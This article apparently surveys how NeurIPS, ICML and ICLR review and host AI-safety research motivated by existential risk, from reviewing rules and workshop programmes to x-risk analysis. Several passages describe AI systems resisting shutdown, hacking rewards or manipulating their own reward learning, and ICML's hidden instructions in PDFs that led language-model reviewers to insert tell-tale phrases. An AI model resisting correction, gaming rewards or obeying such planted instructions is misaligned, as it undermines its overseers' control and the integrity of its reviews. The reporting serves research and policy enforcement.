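# How NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have received research motivated by existential risk from AI

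## How the conferences select work, and what an existential-risk framing is

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three main conferences of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Their full names are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. Unlike most scientists, machine learning researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings rather than journals, so a paper at one of these three helps considerably when a researcher looks for a job or a grant. The conferences have also become very large. ICLR received fewer than 500 submissions in 2017 and over 11,600 in 2025, according to *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset* (Sun, Shen and van der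 Schaar, 2025).

Some of the people who submit papers to these conferences think that advanced AI could end in disaster for all of humanity. The worry predates the technology. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected that argument and many later ones in the book *Superintelligence*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the start of the field's current, more experimental phase to shortly after the book appeared. By then the book and the success of deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks) were attracting researchers and money.

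An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Burden et al. include any risk from AI that matters morally at least as much as extinction. Authors use an existential-risk framing when they say their research matters because it helps reduce such a risk or a similarly catastrophic one. The term covers only stated reasons, so one paper can have the framing while another with the same theorem and experiments does not.

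### One paper's path through review

Suppose some researchers train a language model not to resist being switched off. In their introduction, they write that future systems that do resist could permanently escape human control. They submit the paper to the main track of NeurIPS 2026, the peer-reviewed programme whose accepted papers appear in the proceedings. The main text can be up to nine pages long, and the researchers leave their names out because authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities.

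According to the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, reviewers next bid for the papers they would like to read on OpenReview, the website used to run the process. Each reviewer assigned to the shutdown paper writes an assessment and scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence. An area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, then writes a first meta-review telling the authors what they would have to answer to change the outcome. This early meta-review is new in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*.

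The authors can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters, but they cannot upload a revised paper. They then discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair, except in the last phase of the discussion, which is closed to them. The area chair writes a final meta-review and goes through the decision with a senior area chair, who takes it to the programme chairs.

An area chair at NeurIPS may overrule unanimous reviewers if they write a justification as thorough as a full review. ICLR also expects its area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, rather than rely on scores alone.

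The conferences differ in when authors can change the text. ICLR lets them revise the paper, including its title and abstract, during the public discussion. It compares the revision with the original, and reviewers may ignore excessive changes. At NeurIPS, authors can change the title or abstract only after acceptance, and the new version must not differ substantially from what the reviewers read. An ICLR author can therefore soften a paper's stated motivation while reviewers are still deciding.

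### Where a stated motivation enters the scoring

Reviewers can check the shutdown paper's training method and experiments without having a view on existential risk. Under ICML's 2026 instructions, they assess soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness covers the proofs, the experiments and the support for the claims, and reviewers must judge it separately from impact. For significance, they consider whether the paper addresses "an important or relevant problem". The stated motivation matters most for this criterion, since the instructions give reviewers grounds to rate the paper higher if they take loss of control seriously and lower if they consider it science fiction.

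ICLR asked its 2026 reviewers four questions, including whether the approach is "well motivated" and what the significance of the work is. The general guidelines of NeurIPS define significance more by use to the field, meaning whether the results matter to the community and whether others will build on them. Under that definition, reviewers who reject a paper's motivation entirely could still give it a good score if they want to use its method.

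A motivation can also lower a paper's soundness score. All three conferences tell reviewers to check whether claims have support, and this would include a statement in the shutdown paper that its result makes catastrophe less likely. An experiment on a present-day model supports a claim about a far more capable one only with further assumptions. A reviewer who objects to this gap between evidence and claim may dislike the subject or may be doing the job properly, and the wording of the review does not always show which.

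NeurIPS authors choose a contribution type at submission, which changes how reviewers interpret the criteria. "Use-inspired" papers need a real use case based on the existing needs of people outside the conference, so this type is a poor fit for work on dangers from systems nobody has built. "Concept and feasibility" papers may present ideas too large to validate in one paper. This suits long-range arguments better, though the bar for significance and originality is high and the claims must still be strongly supported. In the handbook, the organisers also acknowledge to area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". They name no subjects, so the sentence is evidence that they see a general bias toward mainstream approaches, but not evidence about existential risk in particular.

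### Four ways the concern can be present

How much a reviewer has to engage with the risk depends on where it appears in the paper. In some papers, the argument for the risk is the content, so a reviewer has to judge that argument. One example is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's work on AI "drives". According to Burden et al., Omohundro proposed that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goal, since both help with almost any goal. ICML now has separate reviewing instructions for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a method, theorem or experiment.

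Elsewhere the risk motivates a technical result that stands without it. Soares and colleagues asked what value a system should place on letting its overseers press an off switch. Set the value too low and the system resists. Set it too high and the system has a reason to make the overseers press. If the system is exactly indifferent, it has an incentive to gamble, and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. A reader can check this reasoning and shrug at the motive, as a reviewer could with the invented shutdown paper. (Both Omohundro's and Soares's papers appeared outside the three conferences.)

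The concern may also appear only in a single sentence or in an appendix. For example, a paper might test a method for recognising inputs unlike a model's training data on medical scans, and end with a remark that the method might one day help to catch dangerous behaviour in more capable systems. Most reviewers would pass over the remark. If it were in an appendix, they might never see it, since neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires reviewers to read appendices.

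If a paper's remark about existential risk were deleted, its authors would still have the concern, but nothing in the paper or its reviews could reveal it. Evidence would have to come from interviews, the authors' other writing, or hints such as the funding statement that NeurIPS requires in final versions. That statement must list support from private foundations and charities, but a grant is weak evidence of what its recipients believe.

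These differences affect any count. A search of published papers for words such as "existential" or "catastrophic" finds papers that argue the risk is real and most that openly build on that idea, but it misses papers that were motivated by the risk and don't mention it. Reviewers accepted the medical-scan paper, but that doesn't show they welcomed its last sentence.

### Workshops

Workshops are one-day meetings attached to a conference and proposed by outside teams. Each proposal lists the speakers the team wants and marks which have agreed to come. The conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals, and each winning team then selects its own papers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, includes among its criteria the importance and freshness of the topic, the room for discussion, the diversity and experience of the team, and an answer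 to the question "Why now?" It also bars organisers from giving talks at their own workshop. NeurIPS publishes no workshop papers in its proceedings, so authors can present early work at a workshop and submit it to a main track later.

NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, about 22 percent. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and the chairs also tried to balance research areas, so a proposal may have been rejected because another on the same theme was accepted. Competition is also growing at ICLR, which held workshops for the eighth year in 2026, according to *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues. ICML's advice for 2026 uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic with broad interest that will probably not make a proposal stand out, and recommends something narrower.

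When a conference accepts a workshop on catastrophic risk, a few chairs and reviewers have judged the topic and the organising team worth including. The workshop's organisers then run their own selection of papers, often relying on people who already share the concern. Both decisions are weak evidence of how a main-track reviewer with no stake in the subject would react.

### Which reviews the public can read

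ICLR is the most open of the three conferences. It posts unsigned reviews on OpenReview at the start of the discussion period, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. It keeps rejected papers online with their reviews, and it keeps withdrawn papers online too. Sun and colleagues count more than 36,000 review threads for accepted and rejected papers from 2017 to 2025.

NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews and meta-reviews of accepted papers after the decisions. They publish those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. NeurIPS authors have two weeks to opt in and must do so under their own names. NeurIPS had rules for public reviews by its 2021 conference, and ICML was publishing reviews under its opt-in rule by 2024.

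The public record of hostile reviews of existential-risk papers is nearly complete at ICLR but skewed at NeurIPS and ICML, where rejections are public only if the authors chose to show them. Those authors may be prouder of their work than most, or angrier about being rejected.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how consistently the conference selected papers. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's decisions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, or 25.9 percent. Two committees choosing at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 36 percent. People were startled that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the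 other accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and asked where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here f is the quality on which reviewers agree, b is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The fitted variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once b is removed, about half of the variance in scores (1.27 out of 2.55) comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with later citations.

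NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. The second committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted 14.9 percent of those that the first rejected. The consistency of decisions had barely changed between the two experiments, although the conference had grown several times over.

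Papers on all subjects are often rejected by one conference and accepted by the next, so this outcome needs no special explanation when a paper has an existential-risk framing. Detecting bias would require data on many papers. If a conference accepted 25 percent of all submissions but only 20 percent of those with the framing, it would take about 560 papers with the framing to detect the difference at the usual statistical thresholds (5 percent significance, 80 percent power). Even then, the lower acceptance rate might reflect weaker papers rather than bias.

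The experiments also can't rule out bias among reviewers, because they measure only disagreement. If every reviewer shared a prejudice against a type of paper, both committees would reject it and their decisions would count as consistent. Cortes and Lawrence therefore see some merit in inconsistent decisions, which can keep one type of paper from always being rejected.

### Reviewing in 2026

Newer problems have made individual decisions even harder to interpret. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for that year's conference and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4 percent of all submissions but 39 percent of those that reached a decision. The organisers ran detectors for machine-written reviews and rejected papers with nonexistent references.

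Midway through the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to what it was before the authors replied, froze the discussions and assigned each paper to a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended.

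For 2026, ICML required authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, and reviewers who failed in this duty put their own submissions at risk. ICML's *LLM Policy* set out two sets of rules for reviewing. Policy A banned the use of language models, except for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their reviews, but not to judge the work.

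The ICML organisers detected violations of Policy A by hiding instructions in each submitted PDF that told any language model reading it to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this method caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, belonging to the 398 reciprocal reviewers among them. These rejections were for the reviewers' violations, not the papers' content. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and acknowledge that the method catches only careless violators.

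The conferences are still changing their rules. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers may use a supplied language model on some of their papers and no language model on the others. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, and to one paper if nobody on the team has published at a major venue. ICLR scheduled the public release of the reviews for 29 October 2026 and the decisions for 9 December.

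## Workshop programmes from 2015 to 2021

In December 2015, NIPS hosted Algorithms Among Us, a symposium on how machine learning might affect society. Two-thirds of the session time went to AI at or beyond the human level. The symposium ran from 3 pm to 9 pm on 10 December, according to Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015). Adrian Weller of Cambridge, Michael Osborne of Oxford and Murray Shanahan of Imperial organised it. Their call asked machine learning researchers to think about the "present and future consequences of our work", particularly in privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They also warned that a field that stayed out of the public debate could be harmed by it, and gave genetic engineering as a precedent.

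This call gave little indication that Nick Bostrom would speak. *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists three panels, and only the first kept to near-term issues. The second was about whether, how and when anyone would build human-level AI. After dinner Bostrom gave a talk, and Percy Liang of Stanford gave another on how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do. The eight members of the last panel, "What if we succeed?", discussed which research was worth starting at once if human-level AI would eventually arrive.

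### The panel debate of 2015

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was already famous for comparing worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that at the symposium he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. His main argument was that even the best forecasters can't see five years ahead, so predictions about later dates are useless. Shanahan answered that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. That is a fair answer, though it leaves open whether research begun in 2015 would help by then.

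Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, compared progress towards general AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number behind them. He also doubted that advanced systems would be dangerous in the way people feared, saying that they "won't have the drives that make humans do bad things to each other" (Conn, 2015, *The AI Wars*). He could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine. Omohundro had already argued, in his work on AI drives, that nobody has to build the instinct in. Neither Conn nor Krakovna reports that anyone on the panels made this point.

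Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He meant that the dangers were not imminent, although the media tended to suggest they were, and that the research problems deserved far more thought and money. He listed some of these problems: keeping a system's goals stable, making it interruptible, containing it in a sandbox, and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems.

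Conn concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and hardly at all about whether to do it. This may slightly overstate their agreement. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which co-sponsored the symposium, and Krakovna had helped to organise it. Krakovna writes that Ng endorsed long-term safety research as long as someone else did it. The remarks Conn quotes are vaguer. Ng was glad that "other parts of society" were studying "ethical parts of AI". He thought unemployment was the biggest challenge. Two of the best-known researchers in the field were therefore willing to debate long-term risk in front of their colleagues for an evening, though they didn't want to work on it themselves.

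### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

The workshops of the next two years had a more modest subject, the reliability of machine learning. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona that December, and at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, helped organise all three.

In the call for papers for the first meeting, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well so far would continue to do so when its inputs changed, giving self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. He also referred to AI systems that are "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the title of an open letter on research priorities that FLI had published in January 2015. Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence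 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The other three, besides Steinhardt, were Liang, Weller and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had all taken part in the 2015 symposium.

For the NIPS meeting, the organisers added a question about systems operating "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". They also added a topic. Steinhardt's second call, *CfP* (2016), named five areas of interest, including value learning, the problem of getting a system to learn what people want when their wishes are too complicated to write down. The workshop book (NIPS, 2016) lists only four areas, omitting value learning.

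In 2017, people who read only the conference's own programme again saw less about long-term concerns than people who read the call for papers. The long call that Weller sent to mailing lists (*CfP*, 2017) included questions on value alignment and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. ICML's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, covers robustness, awareness of change, and adaptation, with a sentence on human factors. The organisers may have thought that value alignment would put off a general audience, or they may just have needed a shorter text.

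The talks in Barcelona were mostly practical. D. Sculley presented a checklist for testing machine learning systems in production, Mykel Kochenderfer described an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" was the talk closest to alignment, and some of the posters were closer still. Krakovna picked out three papers from the workshop as relevant to long-term safety (Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*). In one, Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that tries to maximise its reward while still learning what the reward is, and so has an incentive to manipulate the learning process. In another, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked what can go wrong if a robot is too willing to let people switch it off.

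CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts all 29 papers at the workshop as AI safety. Krakovna's description, that the workshop "also covered long-term problems", fits the schedule better. Krakovna also lists main-track papers, including one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on robots that learn a person's goals from instructive demonstrations. So researchers with these interests did not depend on workshops to present their work, at least when they had a technical result.

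### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

Alignment became part of a workshop's title on 9 December 2017, when NIPS hosted *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and their fellow organisers began their call with the idea that an autonomous agent should share the objectives of the people it affects. Designers of artificial agents, they argued, should expect a problem familiar to economists, who study how employers struggle to give employees the right incentives. Learning agents were already finding ways to "hack" their rewards. The organisers wanted answers "as AI capabilities develop", but did not say what would happen without them.

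This programme focused much more on alignment than those of the Reliable Machine Learning workshops. Satinder Singh spoke about agents that ask before causing side effects, and Leike about learning reward functions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, discussed what AI researchers could learn from incomplete contracts. Paul Christiano spoke about learning from human feedback, which later became a standard part of training chatbots. Goodfellow returned to give a talk titled "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI". The day ended with an informal discussion of open problems in alignment.

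The Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop seems to have had no direct successor in 2018. That year NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the security of machine learning, and ICML and two other conferences jointly held *DISE1* (2018), a workshop on safety-critical engineering. Both subjects overlap with long-term safety, but an engineer could attend either workshop without hearing about it.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

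In 2019, ICLR held workshops on separate topics for the first time, including one called Safe Machine Learning. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together near-term and long-term safety researchers. To do this, the organisers used a taxonomy that Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2018, which divides safety problems into three areas.

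| Area | The task | Topics at the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Set out what the system is for | Fairness, learning people's preferences, side effects, reward hacking |
| Robustness | Make the system hold up under disturbances | Safe exploration, worst-case performance, adaptation to change, verification |
| Assurance | Monitor and control the system in operation | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

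The taxonomy sorts problems by what goes wrong, regardless of when the failure happens or how capable the system is. Suppose a company uses its past hiring decisions to train a model that picks job applicants, and the model copies the prejudices in those decisions. The designers wanted good employees but specified agreement with past managers. A far more advanced agent that exploits a flaw in its objective would have the same kind of fault, so both belong under specification. Likewise, work on the privacy of medical records and work on agents that might resist shutdown both belong under assurance.

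This gave the two groups a reason to attend the same workshop, and newcomers could take part without first taking a view on superintelligence. But the taxonomy leaves out the size of the harm, which matters to someone who thinks that loss of control could end in extinction and is therefore a far more serious problem than a biased hiring model. The panellists at the workshop agreed that interpretability research helps with every safety problem, and that gaming a reward resembles finding an adversarial example for it, but they cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones.

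According to Krakovna, the workshop accepted 35 papers, 30 on near-term safety and only 5 on long-term safety. Of the 30 near-term papers, 14 were on adversarial examples, 5 on interpretability, 3 on safe reinforcement learning, 3 on other kinds of robustness, 2 on fairness, 2 on verification and 1 on privacy. About 100 people attended.

Long-term safety therefore made up a seventh of the papers at a workshop whose organisers had set out to include it. The choice of reviewers is unlikely to explain this small share, since the more than 40 listed included Christiano, Leike and several others who worked on alignment, alongside specialists in fairness and adversarial examples (ICLR, 2019). Krakovna attributes the 14 papers on adversarial examples to the mix of submissions, because half of the near-term submissions were on that subject. She gives no such figure for long-term submissions, so their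 acceptance rate can't be compared with that of the rest.

The five long-term papers also varied. Ryan Carey tested an agent that limits how hard it optimises, using simple games where the reward it could see differed from the true reward. It did better on the true reward than an ordinary learning agent and an imitator. Vanessa Kosoy proved that an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes if it hands some of its decisions to an adviser, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues measured how well agents avoid disasters in small, unfamiliar simulated worlds. David Krueger and colleagues wrote about hidden incentives. Only Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield dealt with policy, proposing that governments license private regulators and make AI developers buy their services. Most were papers of a familiar kind, with results that readers can check even if they don't share the motivation for the research.

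### From the ICML tutorial to Cooperative AI

The same taxonomy reached ICML within weeks, in a 2019 tutorial also called *Safe Machine Learning*. Tutorials are lectures for researchers from other areas, and conferences have room for only a few. NeurIPS selected nine that year. The presenters concentrated on specification and used two main examples, fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. In the abstract, they justified the subject by the "increasingly dominant role" that machine learning would play in society. One could accept this claim about how widely people will use the technology without expecting the systems to become much more capable.

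Safety and Robustness in Decision Making, a workshop at NeurIPS on 13 December 2019, had no connection with long-term risk despite its title. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Shie Mannor and three others organised it. In their call, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* (2019), they wanted algorithms that perform well despite noise and mistaken assumptions, for use in driving, robotics, power systems, health care, recommendation and finance. The speakers included Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, on combining statistics with expert judgement, and Dimitar Filev of Ford, on self-driving cars. "Safe" in this literature often means that a method has a performance guarantee, so counting workshops by title would wrongly group this one with Aligned Artificial Intelligence.

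The title of the Cooperative AI workshop, held at the online NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, contains neither safety nor alignment, but several of the organisers were interested in both. They included Dario Amodei, who soon afterwards co-founded Anthropic, Allan Dafoe, who studied the governance of AI at Oxford, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Thore Graepel of DeepMind. In *Workshop*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) called for research on machines that can cooperate with each other and with people, and on machines that help people cooperate. Their examples of cooperation ranged from highway driving to disarmament and pandemic preparedness. The political scientist James Fearon spoke about designing the rules of a game as opposed to playing it well. Rohin Shah presented a paper, written with Stuart Russell and others, on the advantages of an agent that assists people over one that first learns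 their reward function and then acts on it.

The Cooperative AI workshop returned in 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists its four best papers. Their titles suggest that they were on learning goals in cooperative games, the growth of knowledge across generations, an approximation for large groups of agents, and games between teams. All four would have fitted into an ordinary workshop on multi-agent learning.

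### How the calls described the future

The call for ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* was the plainest about risks from future systems. The organisers wrote that today's safety issues "may be exacerbated in the future with more advanced systems", and gave the example of systems finding cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective. The organisers of the 2016 NIPS workshop and of Aligned Artificial Intelligence also mentioned growing autonomy or capability, but more briefly. In the first call for Reliable Machine Learning, the only reference to the future was the phrase "the long run". The 2015 symposium's references to the future were in its panel titles.

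Other calls, such as those for Safety and Robustness in Decision Making and for a 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness, were about reliability alone, as was the official abstract of Reliable Machine Learning in 2017. At ICLR in 2021, Jin, Wong and colleagues asked in *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world* how to bring research on robustness closer to the changes that systems meet in practice. *Responsible AI (RAI)*, another workshop at ICLR that year, had safety as a stated goal but focused on decisions in areas such as lending, policing and health care.

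No organiser mentioned human extinction in any of these calls. The phrase "existential risk" occurs once, in the second call for Reliable Machine Learning, but only as part of the name of a sponsor, CSER. The word "catastrophically" occurs twice in the ICLR call, in questions about whether one can be sure that a trained system or a learning algorithm will never fail badly. A keyword search would find both calls, although neither is framed around existential risk.

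Some organisers clearly had larger dangers in mind. Critch and Taylor, for example, worked at an institute that existed to address those dangers. For this period, the people and sponsors behind a workshop are therefore often a better guide to its motive than its call for papers.

### Whether the subject was marginal

Research motivated by existential risk from AI had a small share of the workshops. Reliable Machine Learning was one of at least 23 workshops in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), one of 50 at NIPS in 2016 and one of 22 in the programme of ICML (2017). Only part of each day-long workshop dealt with long-term questions. ICML also held one workshop on music discovery in each of those two years. An established small speciality could expect one workshop a year, so that number is not a sign of either hostility or enthusiasm.

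The events also depended on very few people. Weller helped to organise the 2015 symposium and all three editions of Reliable Machine Learning. Steinhardt organised those three editions and Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Hadfield-Menell had a part in the last three of those four events and then spoke at ICLR in 2019. If two or three of these people had been busy, there might have been almost no such events in 2016 and 2017.

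Attendance is harder to judge because workshops held on the same day compete for an audience. Safe Machine Learning drew 100 people, while nearly 4,000 attended NIPS in 2015 and nearly 6,000 in 2016. The organisers of a 2017 ICML workshop on self-driving cars, a much better funded subject, hoped for at least 200.

The speakers, however, were prominent. LeCun, Ng and Legg ran or advised some of the world's largest AI laboratories, and Cynthia Dwork, who sat on two of the 2015 panels, was a founder of the mathematical study of privacy. Goodfellow, who invented a leading method for generating images, spoke at three of the later workshops. Their presence shows that the subject was respectable enough to discuss in public, but not that they shared the concern. LeCun and Ng argued against it, and Goodfellow talked about adversarial examples, a topic that already had a large following.

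Outside funders mattered most at the beginning. FLI, which was then distributing $10 million from Elon Musk for safety research, co-sponsored Algorithms Among Us. Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, thanks FLI's Richard Mallah for helping the organisers set it up, and reports a plan to invite FLI's grant recipients, among others, to contribute posters. Mallah also sat on the final panel. An organisation that existed to promote the subject of long-term risk therefore helped produce the most prominent discussion of it in these years. The 2016 NIPS workshop had support from CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that treated advanced AI as a potential global catastrophic risk.

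Later sums were very small. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $2,539 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,500 for best-paper awards at an ICLR workshop on trustworthy machine learning, and then $3,000 for another on security and safety. It filed all three under potential risks from advanced AI, which shows that a funder could see a link to long-term risk in workshops mainly about security. The total of about $9,000 could pay for prizes and a few travel costs, but it could not create a research area, and the conferences' workshop chairs still decided which proposals to accept.

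### The proposals that failed

These programmes show only the proposals that were accepted. Packt Hub (2019), a technology news site, reported that NeurIPS received 140 workshop proposals in 2018 and 111 in 2019, and that it accepted 51 of the 2019 proposals. In 2022, the year of the ML Safety Workshop, it accepted 63 of 106 (NeurIPS, 2022). Acceptance rates in 2019 and 2022 were much higher than the 22 percent of 2026, but the chairs still rejected 60 proposals in 2019. If five of those had been about catastrophic risk, that would indicate considerable resistance to the subject, but if none were, its absence from the programme would reflect the choices of the researchers who cared about it more than those of the chairs.

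Even a list of the rejected titles would not settle this. Under the rules for 2019, reviewers wrote assessments of each proposal, and the chairs then decided by "consensus and judgement", without adding up scores (NeurIPS, 2019). One criterion was how a workshop differed from the hundreds that NeurIPS had already hosted, so the chairs could have turned down a second Aligned Artificial Intelligence just because it resembled the first.

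## Workshop programmes from 2022 to 2026

On 9 December 2022 NeurIPS hosted the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, usually called the ML Safety Workshop. As far as its organisers knew, it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. None of the calls for papers from the previous seven years mentioned human extinction, which supports their claim, although Bostrom had spoken at the 2015 NIPS symposium.

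The organisers also offered $100,000 in prizes, about eleven times the total of the three small grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made to earlier workshops. Half was for the best papers. The other half was for papers that discussed how the work "relates to the reduction of catastrophic or existential risks", in the words of the ML Safety Newsletter. These papers had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or with strategies for reducing it. Conference prizes for explaining why one's research mattered were probably rare. The sum was not extraordinary for 2022, as the same issue of the newsletter advertised a forecasting competition with $625,000 in prizes and an essay contest with single prizes of up to $1.5 million.

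The workshop took place online. NeurIPS's tracking sheet lists at least 14 other online workshops that year, including those on climate change and deep reinforcement learning, so the format is weak evidence of how the conference regarded the subject.

### The four areas of ML safety

The organisers used "ML safety" to cover four areas of research, which they took from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Dan Hendrycks was then at Berkeley and went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the workshop and its prizes.

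Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, such as attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people identify hazards, such as a hidden function planted in a model. Alignment research is about steering what systems do. Systemic safety research covers hazards in how people deploy and handle AI, and includes using machine learning to improve computer security or political leaders' decisions.

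The first three areas largely overlap with the DeepMind taxonomy that organisers had used in 2019. Systemic safety adds research that does not have to make any AI system safer. The argument for including better malware detection, for example, is that cyberattacks could lead to conflict between great powers, which would push them to develop AI weapons. A reader could want better malware detection without accepting any step of this argument.

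The organisers described the areas differently to different readers. On an online forum whose members already worried about AI, they wrote that monitoring could help people understand the goals of advanced systems, and that alignment included making agents "corrigible", or willing to accept correction. The newsletter described monitoring in terms of malicious use and unexpected functions, and mentioned existential risk only in its description of the second prize. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building*, a list of its projects, describes the workshop without mentioning existential risk. Hendrycks had reasons for a broad definition. He had argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns.

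### What an x-risk analysis asks of an author

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out in detail how researchers could explain the bearing of their work on existential risk. They wrote for people who might think the risk remote. They acknowledged that many consider it improbable, with some estimates in the single digits of percent over the next century, and argued that rare but severe events deserve preparation anyway, as the COVID-19 pandemic had shown. In their view, safety research lacked a proper analysis of risk, and they borrowed one from engineering:

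Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), by building far from towns (exposure) or by giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that, among their areas of research, robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment reduces the hazard from the model itself, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

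Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. They write that if humanity lost control of a powerful system, this ability might be zero and the risk would be unlimited. They call the equation notional, and it works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because taken literally it would make every existential hazard infinitely bad and so give no help in choosing between them.

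They measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so a system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. For most products there comes a point where further nines are not worth their cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such point exists for a failure that humanity could not survive even once. On a simple model in which catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average.

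Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, so a paper may count even if it reduces risk only indirectly, for example by improving an organisation's attitude to safety or making a safety feature cheaper. This makes the analysis realistic but also easy for authors to complete, since almost any work on reliability affects one of these indirect factors.

The requirements about capabilities are much harder to meet. A new training method might make a model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but also better at everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not count this as a clear gain for safety, because more intelligence can make a system safer or more dangerous. They call the general improvement a "capabilities externality" and ask researchers to measure it, in this case by reporting both how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs and how accurately it labels ordinary images.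 The method improves the balance between safety and capabilities only if detection improves by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.
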